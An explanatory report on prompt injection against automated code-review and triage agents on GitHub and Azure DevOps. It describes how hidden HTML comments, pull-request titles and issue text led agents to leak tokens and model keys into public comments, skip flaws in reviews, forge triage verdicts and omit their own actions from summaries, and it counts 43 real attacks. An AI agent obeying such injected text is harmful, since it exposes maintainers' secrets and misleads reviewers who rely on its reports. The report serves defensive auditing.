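# Injected text in coding agents: how logs, configuration files and pull-request text can steer or halt automated code review

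## How automated review agents work and why the text they read can direct them

In automated code review, software examines a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Older tools apply fixed checks, such as whether the code compiles and the tests pass. Many projects now add a language model. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs tools and changes code over several steps. A review agent is a coding agent or bot that automatically comments on, approves or rejects proposed changes. Much of what a review agent reads comes from people the project's maintainers don't know. If some of that text reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The planted text is called injected text, wherever it appears.

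The arrangement is common on GitHub, the code-hosting platform where most of the published research took place. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, ran injection attacks against live review pipelines in their own repositories. In September 2026 they also searched GitHub for the configuration files that start such agents, and found about 30,300 that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of public set-ups. A project with three such files counts three times, some of the files may never run, and some do jobs other than review. The search also misses private repositories and the hosted review services that need no such file.

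### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose a volunteer notices that a small open-source library misreads dates in leap years. She doesn't have permission to change the library's repository (the project's files and their history), so she fixes the bug in her own copy, which GitHub calls a fork. She then opens a pull request, a request that the maintainers merge her change, and writes its title and description.

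GitHub lets a project attach a workflow to an event, such as the opening of a pull request. A workflow is a scripted job, defined by a file in the repository, that GitHub starts when the event occurs. The job runs on a runner, a server that carries out the steps in order. All the steps of a job share one runner, so a later step can use whatever an earlier step left on the disk. An agent in one step may therefore be able to access a credential left by the step before it.

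Before a review agent starts, the platform has to determine how much access to trust the run with. A secret is a key or token that gives access to a repository, cloud account or paid service, and a review agent usually needs at least one to pay for the model. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes two similar triggers that give runs very different access. Under `pull_request`, a run from a fork gets a read-only repository token and no other secrets, because the outside contributor controls the workflow file. Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow file comes from the project's default branch, and the run gets the project's secrets and a more powerful token.

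For the volunteer this has an odd result. In the review workflow that Anthropic documents, a pull request from a fork of a public repository gets no review at all, since the run has no key for the model. The Claude action also refuses by default to start for an account without write access to the repository. A maintainer who wants automated review of outside contributions therefore has to loosen something, and Isbarov and colleagues describe `pull_request_target` as the natural choice for the purpose. (In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout step so that it refuses the commonest unsafe ways of fetching a fork's code under that trigger.)

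If the maintainers have loosened it, the workflow checks out the code, which means copying the repository's files onto the runner. The action then assembles a prompt containing the task and the project's standing guidance, sometimes including an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md that the agent loads from the repository. In several of the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the prompt also contains the pull request's description, word for word.

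The model usually needs more than the prompt to finish its task. It makes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out, for instance to open a file or list the changed lines. The program returns the result, called tool output, to the model as more text. The model then makes another call or writes its answer. The Claude action resubmits the whole conversation at each step, so the model still receives text from the first step when it reaches the last. Anthropic lets operators cap the number of turns and list the permitted tools in the workflow. With a plain-text prompt, the model has no shell or GitHub access unless the workflow grants it.

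Some tools sit outside the runner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as document stores and ticket trackers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and by July 2026 its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that an assistant can use MCP to fetch issues and comments on demand. This matters to defenders because the agent chooses some of what it reads as it works, so nobody can list all of it in advance.

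At the end, the agent reports its decision or findings on the change. In the documented Claude workflow, it posts a comment beside each problem, or one summary comment if it found none. Without the setting that tells it to post, the findings stay in the run's log, where a maintainer has to look for them.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

By now the model's input holds text from the vendor, the maintainers, the volunteer, the library's past contributors and perhaps an outside service. The check on who may start a run helps little here, because it covers only the account that triggered the event and not the people who wrote the rest of the text. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, writes that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and that the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction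 by where it came from (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains where the comparison fails. A database treats commands and data as different things, so a programmer can use a parameterised query to ensure that the engine never executes the user's input. A language model makes no such distinction, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should plan to reduce its likelihood and impact.

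Vendors wrap each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal representation of a passage follows its tag. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. Then they ran a conversation about gardening through the model with every line tagged as user text. The classifier still identified passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, compared with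 2% for user text.

Ye and colleagues also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The gardening result comes from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though their checks on other models showed the same pattern.

There is also a formal argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

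½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, to pick a number for illustration, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time, and an agent that reads thousands of passages a day will hit that 1% often.

At the model's input layer the overlap is certain, because the word "should" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption look reasonable but don't prove it. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but not a low failure rate. It also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, an exception defenders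 can use today.

Some researchers are trying to train models to make the missing distinction between instructions and data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a training method that wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed, numbered block, and teaches the model to act only on an explicit call that names the blocks. One of its two test models was a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, which is much smaller than the models that review code in production.

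Models do not follow every instruction they read. Of the nine models that Isbarov and colleagues compared, six refused every instruction in a pull-request or issue description to leak data or skew a review. But this refusal is learned behaviour, and an operator cannot rely on it as a programmer relies on a parameterised query.

### Indirect prompt injection and its three outcomes

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it and never touches the system directly. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications of their own. They also tried it on GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed,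 by placing text in a comment inside a software package. The injection worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger applications.

The main change since then is that the model can do more after it reads the text. In 2023, Copilot could suggest a bad line of code to a human, while a review agent today may have a repository token and a shell. Nakibly and Babo describe this as a confused-deputy setting, because anyone with an account can write an issue or pull request and the maintainers' own agents read it. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an unprivileged party talks into acting on its behalf.

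Greshake and colleagues listed six kinds of threat, from fraud to self-spreading text. Three outcomes are enough to describe the threats to a review pipeline, and they correspond roughly to their categories of intrusion, manipulated content and availability. The leap-year pull request can illustrate each outcome harmlessly.

First, the agent takes an action that no maintainer asked for. The volunteer's description includes an instruction for any automated reader to mark the request as urgent, and the agent does so with its labeling tool. A wrong label is trivial, but injected text can trigger the agent's other tools in the same way, and David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

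Injected text can also change the agent's verdict. Suppose a fix mishandles the last day of February, and a note in the pull request presents the error as an agreed convention. The agent might praise the tests and leave the error out of its review. Isbarov and colleagues tested a serious version of this, using a contribution that contained both a flawed security check and injected text. Claude flagged the flaw only when the injected text was absent.

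Finally, injected text can stop the run. The volunteer pastes in an enormous table of dates, the agent uses up its permitted turns reading it, and the job ends before any comment appears. A refusal by the model has the same effect. The failure is silent if the maintainers take the lack of comments to mean a lack of problems. The availability test in *GitInject* wasted money but didn't halt anything. One oversized pull request cost the repository's owner $1.11 in model fees when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

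Some of these outcomes are much easier to notice than others. An unwanted action usually leaves something to find, such as a label, a comment or a leaked token, and Isbarov and colleagues could score most of those attacks by querying the repository. A changed verdict is harder to notice because it consists of a sentence the reviewer left out. They needed a second model to judge those cases, and then read every judgment themselves.

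### Willison's three conditions for serious harm

The worst unwanted action is data theft, which Willison says becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Stealing data from an agent that meets all three conditions is easy. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, so vendors have mostly fixed reported cases by blocking the agent's means of sending data out.

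A review agent can meet all three conditions without anyone planning it. The private data may be the repository token, the key that pays for the model, or the source code of a closed project. The untrusted content is the pull request. A comment on a public pull request can carry the data out, since anyone can read it and posting it is the agent's job. People tend to overlook this route because they picture a network connection to a hostile server. MCP makes it easier to combine all three by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which by itself could read public issues, reach private repositories and open pull requests.

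The test covers only data theft, so a pipeline can pass it and still be unsafe. Changing a verdict requires only the second condition and a maintainer who trusts the review. Isbarov and colleagues made reviewers overlook the flawed security check without using a shell or stealing a credential. A public library with no secrets on its runner could merge the February error the same way.

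## Tracing pull-request and issue text into the agent's prompt

Securing a review pipeline requires knowing what text reaches the model and how it gets there. An auditor can trace this one field at a time, where a field is any separate place someone can put text, such as a pull request's title. For each field, the auditor records who can write to it, whether its text enters the prompt automatically, whether a person sees the same text as the model, and which secrets and tools are available when the text reaches the model.

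Suppose the leap-year library is a public repository with two agents. A review agent runs on every pull request under the `pull_request_target` trigger, so it has access to the project's secrets. A triage agent sorts each new issue (a bug report or request), and the maintainers have given it a shell so it can try to reproduce bugs. A separate nightly job publishes new versions without using an agent. One maintainer also runs a coding agent on her laptop under her own account.

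| Text field | Who can write it | Enters the prompt automatically? | Does a person see the same text? | Secrets and tools present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request title | Anyone with an account | Yes | Yes | Model key, token that can comment and label; file reading |
| Pull-request description | Anyone with an account | Yes | Not always, since the page hides some text | Model key, token that can comment and label; file reading |
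| Commit messages | The contributor | No, but the agent can fetch them | Only if they open the commits | Model key, token that can comment and label; file reading |
| Comments in the changed code | The contributor | No, but the agent reads the changed lines | Yes, if they read every line | Model key, token that can comment and label; file reading |
| Issue title | Anyone with an account | Yes | Yes, but perhaps after the run | Model key, token that can edit issues; shell; cache shared with the nightly job |
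| Issue body | Anyone with an account | Yes | Not always, since the page hides some text | Model key, token that can edit issues; shell; cache shared with the nightly job |
| Issue comments | Anyone with an account | No, but the agent can fetch them | Not always, since the page hides some text | Model key, token that can edit issues; shell; cache shared with the nightly job |
| Any of these, read by the maintainer's own agent | Anyone with an account | No, the agent fetches them when she asks | Not always | Everything her account can reach, including other repositories |

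Instruction files, logs and API responses need rows of their own.

The second column records who wrote the text, which the check on who started the run doesn't cover. When a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request, the auditor should still enter the stranger as the author.

To fill in the third column, the auditor looks in the workflow file for placeholders that GitHub replaces with text from the event. The auditor also needs to check the source code of any action (a packaged step that a workflow calls), because an action can assemble its own prompt. The source code of Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, for example, inserted the pull-request title into the prompt, so a maintainer reading only the workflow file would not have noticed it.

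For the fourth column, the auditor compares the web page with the raw text, which GitHub shows in its editing view. The last column, which takes the most work, covers the token's permissions, every secret in the job's environment, the tools the agent may call, and anything the job shares with other jobs. The most urgent rows are those where a stranger can write the text and the last column lists many items.

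### Workflows that paste a stranger's text into the prompt

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described workflows that put the text of an issue, pull request or commit message straight into the agent's prompt (Daelman, *PromptPwnd*). The agent in these workflows also holds a powerful token and has tools for editing the repository's issues or running commands, so anyone who can open an issue can try to direct those tools.

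Daelman names four products that projects set up this way: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action and GitHub's AI Inference. By default, the Claude and Codex actions don't run for someone without write access, so they are exposed only if a project switches that check off, using `allowed_non_write_users` for Claude or `allow-users` for Codex. Codex has a second protection, which the project must also have weakened. GitHub's AI Inference becomes dangerous when a project turns on its connection to GitHub's MCP server, because injected text can then reach tools that run with a privileged token. An auditor can find all of these settings with a text search, and Aikido has published free rules for the scanner Opengrep that look for the wider pattern.

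Aikido's tests of the Claude setting also show that a "no" in the third column offers little protection. Daelman reports that with the write-access check off, an attacker could almost always leak a privileged token, even when the workflow pasted in nothing and Claude fetched the text with its own tools. The post gives no number of attempts, so "almost always" is hard to turn into a rate. Removing the placeholders from a prompt changes how the text reaches the agent, but the agent still has the same token.

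The best-documented case in *PromptPwnd* is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. A workflow there used a Gemini model to sort incoming issues and passed each issue's title and body into the prompt through environment variables. Environment variables keep the text from running as a shell command, but they don't prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads the text. The agent could edit issues, and it had a model key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido tested the attack in a private copy of the repository, using test credentials and no valid Google token. The model copied the credentials into a public-facing field. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

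Aikido also claims that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. It doesn't name them, and the same post says that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths, so "affects" probably means that Aikido found a risky configuration, not that anyone attacked those companies. Aikido sells a scanner for this kind of mistake, so its claim calls for some caution, but the Google case shows that a large, competent company did make it.

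### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that run on GitHub. Guan found the first alone, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, to try the same approach on the others. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names the method after the command-and-control servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. This method needs no such server because GitHub carries the injected text in and the stolen secrets out.

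| Agent | Field that carried the injected text | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull-request title | Model key and repository token, in a pull-request comment and the run's log | Rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command, revised the documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Model key, in a public comment | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
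| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue's body | Four credentials, in a file the agent committed | Closed the report, reopened it, paid $500 |

In the Claude case, the injected text was in the pull request's title, a short field where any maintainer looking at the list of pull requests would notice something wrong. But GitHub starts the workflow as soon as the pull request opens, so the run may finish before anyone looks. The action also placed no limit on the agent's tools and passed it all the job's environment variables. Claude then reported the secrets it found as if they were a security finding, in the comment it was supposed to post anyway.

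Because GitHub withholds secrets from fork runs by default, an outsider's pull-request title is dangerous only in a repository that has loosened that rule. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't count them. The fork rule doesn't block the Gemini attack, because issues don't come from forks. Any account that can open an issue may be able to start the agent with access to the project's secrets. The triage rows in the library's table therefore deserve more attention than the review rows.

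The vendors disagreed with Guan about what had gone wrong. Anthropic said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command the demonstration had used to list running processes. Guan objects that other commands can obtain the same information, so an operator should allow only listed tools instead of blocking harmful ones. GitHub first called the Copilot report a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said it couldn't reproduce the result. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this leak. GitHub then reopened the report and described the cause as a known architectural limitation.

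None of the three cases received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to SecurityV0's *The Incident* (2026). The vendors handled them through their bug-bounty programmes, which pay researchers for private reports. There is a reasonable case for this, because a CVE usually identifies a defect that a new version removes, and no version of these agents removes the model's tendency to follow text. If the agents will always be vulnerable to prompt injection, documentation may be the better place to warn about it.

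This defence works poorly for the Claude action. Anthropic rated the problem critical and changed the software in response, as vendors do with defects. A project that had pinned its workflow to an older version of the action would have kept the vulnerable code, and a scanner that checks software against the CVE catalogue would have found no matching entry. An auditor therefore can't treat a clean scan as evidence that an agent is safe, but can instead read the action's change history and security notes for each version in use.

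### Text that the web page hides

The Copilot attack relied on hidden text, which is absent from the rendered page but present in the raw text the agent receives. GitHub and similar sites let people write in Markdown, a simple formatting language that accepts HTML comments. Browsers don't display these comments, but a model that reads the raw Markdown receives them.

In Guan's demonstration, the visible part of the issue was a harmless request. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot before anything happened, and could have refused. Requiring a maintainer's approval is a sensible rule, but this maintainer had no reason to refuse because the page didn't show all the text Copilot would read.

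GitHub gave this agent more protection than the other two had, but the hidden text got past all of it, even though each layer worked roughly as its designers intended. The software removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, but the shell could still read them from other processes on the same machine. A scanner checked outgoing changes for tokens in their usual format but missed them in another one. A firewall limited the agent's network connections but had to allow GitHub, because the agent's purpose is to send code there. The auditor should therefore fill in the last column with what the whole machine holds, not only the variables the agent is supposed to have.

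Microsoft (2026) reported in June that someone had used the same trick in an issue on a fork of a large open-source documentation project. The fork's workflow let an agent search the repository and create pull requests in response to any issue. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to find out which injected text worked before disclosing or exploiting it. The motive is a guess, but the case shows the technique outside a researcher's own write-up.

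A month later, on 21 July 2026, Manifold Security showed the same problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets an AI assistant read and change things there. The web page hid an HTML comment in a pull request's description, but the API returned it word for word. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) recounts the demonstration, in which a reviewer asked an assistant to review an ordinary-looking pull request. The assistant used a pipeline (an automated job) in another project that the attacker had no access to, read a confidential wiki page there, and posted its contents on the attacker's pull request.

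The assistant was acting with the reviewer's account, which had permission to open that wiki page, so the attacker didn't have to bypass any access controls. This is why the library's table includes its last row. A pull request's author may have access to one project while its reviewer, who is often more senior, has access to twenty, and injected text can make the assistant use the reviewer's access. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, Manifold's researcher Francisco Rosales got the full sequence to work with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave these steps out of the assistant's summary, so the reviewer would have had to read the record of tool calls to learn of them.

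Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can more easily treat it as data. The server applied it to the tools that return wiki pages and pipeline output, but not to the tool that returns pull-request descriptions. Underhill reports the researchers' caution that spotlighting makes an attack harder without ruling it out, so the attack might have worked even with the markers. Still, Microsoft had evidently considered which text was untrustworthy and missed the field that outsiders can most easily fill. A table with one row per field is an effective way to catch such a gap.

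Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, but as of 22 July there was no fix or CVE, according to *Invisible Ink*. In August Microsoft released a hosted version of the server. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports that Farhan Shahnewaz, a Microsoft engineer, recommended it because the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions. That is an advantage over a stray access token in a configuration file, but it doesn't address Manifold's finding, in which the attacker needed only the developer's permissions.

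### Cline's stolen publishing token

The cases above are mostly demonstrations, but in February 2026 the company Cline suffered an unauthorised release of its software after leaving this kind of vulnerability open. Cline makes a coding agent that programmers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Its *Post-mortem* (2026) is an unusually frank account of the incident.

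On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that used Claude to sort incoming issues. It set `allowed_non_write_users` to admit everyone and gave Claude shell access. On 1 January the researcher Adnan Khan privately reported that the workflow was exploitable. Cline didn't act on the report for almost six weeks, until Khan published the finding on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked afterward showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

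At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version added one instruction, which installed a separate program called OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

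How harmful this was depends on one's view of OpenClaw. Cline calls it a legitimate open-source project and says nobody received malicious code. Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, agrees that the program isn't inherently malicious but considers its broad access to a user's system a security risk. Whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

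The post-mortem establishes the unsafe workflow, the ignored report, the botched replacement of the token and the unauthorised release. Cline compared the bad package with the previous one file by file and found only the changed version number and the added install instruction. It also checked every release through its other channels and found nothing wrong. The post-mortem doesn't establish that the thief got the token through an issue title. Cline says only that an attacker "could" have used that route, and the title of Gooding's article calls it "suspected". Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly release jobs, which is some evidence for the route, but it identifies neither the thief nor the issue that carried the injected text. Cline can fairly be cited as a case where a pipeline exposed to prompt injection preceded a real compromise, but not as proof that prompt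 injection caused it.

A quick audit would have missed the suspected route, because the triage workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code or publish anything. However, it shared a GitHub cache, a store of files that jobs save to avoid repeating work, with the nightly release job. Anyone who controlled the triage run could replace files in that cache, and the release job would later load them while holding the publishing tokens.

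The correct entry in the last column included every channel Cline published through from that repository. An auditor who relied on the workflow's permissions would have written only "read the repository, edit issues". In the leap-year library's table, the words "cache shared with the nightly job" mark the same problem and are the most alarming part of the table. Cline has since removed the triage agents and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

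The unauthorised release did get a public advisory two days later, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Unlike the Comment and Control cases, it concerned a specific bad version of a package, which advisory databases handle well.

### Misleading comments inside the code

The remaining row of the table covers comments in the code under review that claim the code is safe. An attacker who writes such comments wants only a favourable verdict and isn't trying to use the agent's tools.

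In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, found that some of them were trying to mislead its automated checks. Their scripts contained thousands of lines, in several languages, meant to convince any AI reviewer that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. Cloudflare took 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. It made 23 versions of each, inserting between 1 and 1,000 misleading comments at random points in the code, and asked seven models whether each version was malicious. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but sorts them into "frontier" systems and cheaper, faster ones.

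| Model | Flagged as malicious, no added comments | With 20 comments | With 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

With 20 comments, average detection across the seven models fell only from 68% to 67%. But the cheaper model that had been the best detector lost 23 percentage points and ended up no better than the rest. A team that had chosen its reviewer by testing it on ordinary malicious code would have picked that model. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than before, apparently because so much reassurance looked suspicious.

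File size probably explains most of the effect that Cloudflare attributes to a low share of comments. Cloudflare also reports that misleading comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, because detection in that group fell to 53%, compared with 67% for the unaltered scripts. But 20 comments make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the under-1% group must contain a disproportionate number of large files. Even without added comments, the models caught only 18% of scripts over three megabytes, compared with at least 94% of those under half a megabyte. Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed detection by between 7 points down and 5 points up.

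The effect of file size is therefore the more important finding, as Cloudflare also says. An attacker who buries a few malicious lines in a huge bundle of ordinary library code doesn't need to add text that steers the model. Some of these files exceeded a model's context window, so the researchers had to cut them, but models also missed malicious code that did fit.

The study also used only malicious scripts, 100 in all, so it can't show how often a model would have flagged innocent code, and a model that flagged every script would have scored 100%. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but running 100 scripts in 23 versions on seven models would take 16,100. Judging whether a customer's script is abusive is also a different task from finding a mistake in a pull request.

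*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), a study closer to code review, found even less effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and varied only the comments. Some versions had no comments, some had honest ones, and some had deceptive ones, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, the effect of deceptive comments on detection ranged from a 5-point drop to a 4-point rise, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The more elaborate deceptions, which Thornton tried on only 30 of the programs, did no better than the simple ones.

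Thornton's explanation is that a model reviewing code can check a comment against that code, while a model writing new code has nothing to check it against. Thornton cites earlier work in which planted comments led code-writing models to produce vulnerable code about 76% of the time. If this explanation is right, an agent that both reviews and repairs code is more exposed when repairing it.

These results may be consistent with the test by Isbarov and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, in which Claude missed a flawed security check once injected text was present. Thornton's comments were fixed in advance and not revised in response to a model's output. An attacker can keep trying, and needs only one version that works on the model a project uses. The average over eight models also offers little assurance about a model that is an exception, as the best detector in Cloudflare's test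 was.

The two studies also disagree about whether to remove comments before the model sees the code. Cloudflare recommends this and calls it highly effective, but its report gives no results for scripts with their original comments removed. Thornton tested it and found that weaker models then caught fewer vulnerabilities, because accurate comments had been helping them. Giving the model the findings of a conventional code scanner worked better, raising detection to 96.9%. However, Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such scanners could detect every flaw in the set, so the figure would probably be lower for flaws that scanners miss.

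## Estimating how often agents on GitHub are targeted

Most of the cases so far came from researchers testing agents, so they show that attacks can work but not how often anyone tries one. In November 2026 Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of attacks on GitHub. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They also searched two million README files, the introductory pages of the repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks). In the issues and pull requests they found 43 attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items searched. That average is a poor guide to any particular project's risk, because the attackers favoured well-known projects and the count covers only text that a web page hides.

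### How the census worked

About two thirds of the items came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments and code reviews. The archive has become patchy, and in August 2026 it held roughly 2% as many issues as the crawl.

When Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates they read were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Google had the same problem when it scanned the open web, where many of the matches were in research papers. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. In README files, it also looked for invisible characters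 and text styled to be invisible, but 105 of the 107 repositories with a finding had used HTML comments, so the simpler search probably missed little hidden text in issues, pull requests and comments.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
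| Contained more than the project's own template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. A template is a form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and maintainers often put guidance in it as HTML comments. A single line for AI agents in a popular project's template would appear in thousands of pull requests, apparently written by thousands of contributors. Nakibly and Babo fetched every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and discarded items whose hidden text all matched a template. They didn't discard text just because it was repeated, since an attacker can post the same thing many times.

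Nakibly and Babo then read the remaining 5,251 items by hand, which was necessary because only 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks were attacks. They defined an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. This excludes maintainers' tests of their own agents and probes that openly identify themselves as harmless tests. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, so some of the 43 may be the work of researchers or bounty hunters. They counted these six anyway because such a service can receive a real secret.

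### The 43 attacks

| Goal | Triage agent | Agent in a build or test job | Review agent | Any agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Make the agent do a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

One account filed 11 of the 16 side jobs on a single day, each in a different one of its own repositories. They were copies of the same bait issue, which required any agent that took on the work to star all of the account's projects first. The other 32 attacks look much more deliberate. Of these, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which an outsider could learn only by reading the project's workflow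 files.

The attackers mostly used established accounts. In the 35 attacks where the author's account still existed, the median account age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old. A rule that ignores new accounts would have stopped very few of these attacks.

Only two attacks addressed a review agent, and both tried to obtain secrets. All eight forged verdicts concerned triage. One, for example, was a fake internal note claiming that someone had already checked the issue. The census therefore contains no hidden instructions for a review agent to approve flawed code. The closest case was a feature request for a small game bot, in which the requester told the coding agent to add a secret reward for them and not to mention it during review. Attackers who want a favourable review may prefer to put their text in the code itself, as some of Cloudflare's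 customers did. Nakibly and Babo didn't search code, so their census would miss such text.

The README files contained four more attacks, but two of these were copies of the other two in renamed repositories. A further search of 250,000 newly created repositories found no attacks in their README files. This makes sense because maintainers write the README, so an attack there would mostly target their own users.

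On 10 November 2026 Nakibly and Babo fetched the 43 attacks again. In 34, the hidden text was still online and intact, one had been edited, and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were bait issues that disappeared when their owner deleted the repositories, so only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed an attack. Several projects had closed the issue, but an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read the text of a closed issue.

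### Hidden text that projects use themselves

The other 2,238 findings are not attacks, but defenders need to know about them because they come through the same channel and are often worded just as forcefully.

Projects wrote 345 of them as defensive notices, mostly in pull-request templates. In more than half of the notices in the crawl, the project tells a contributor's agent to leave part of the form for a human to fill in, and in about a third it asks the agent to identify itself. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, which Nakibly and Babo call content override. About 40% of these are settings for a team's own review agent, such as the language or tone of its comments. Others make a review harder to audit. In one pull request to a project related to the data library pandas, the author hid a full implementation plan for the AI and noted that human reviewers wouldn't see it.

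The largest group, with 1,519 findings in 178 projects, comes from projects coordinating their own agents. The agents leave each other hidden markers, short notes that record who is working on what. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. Insiders wrote 94% of these markers.

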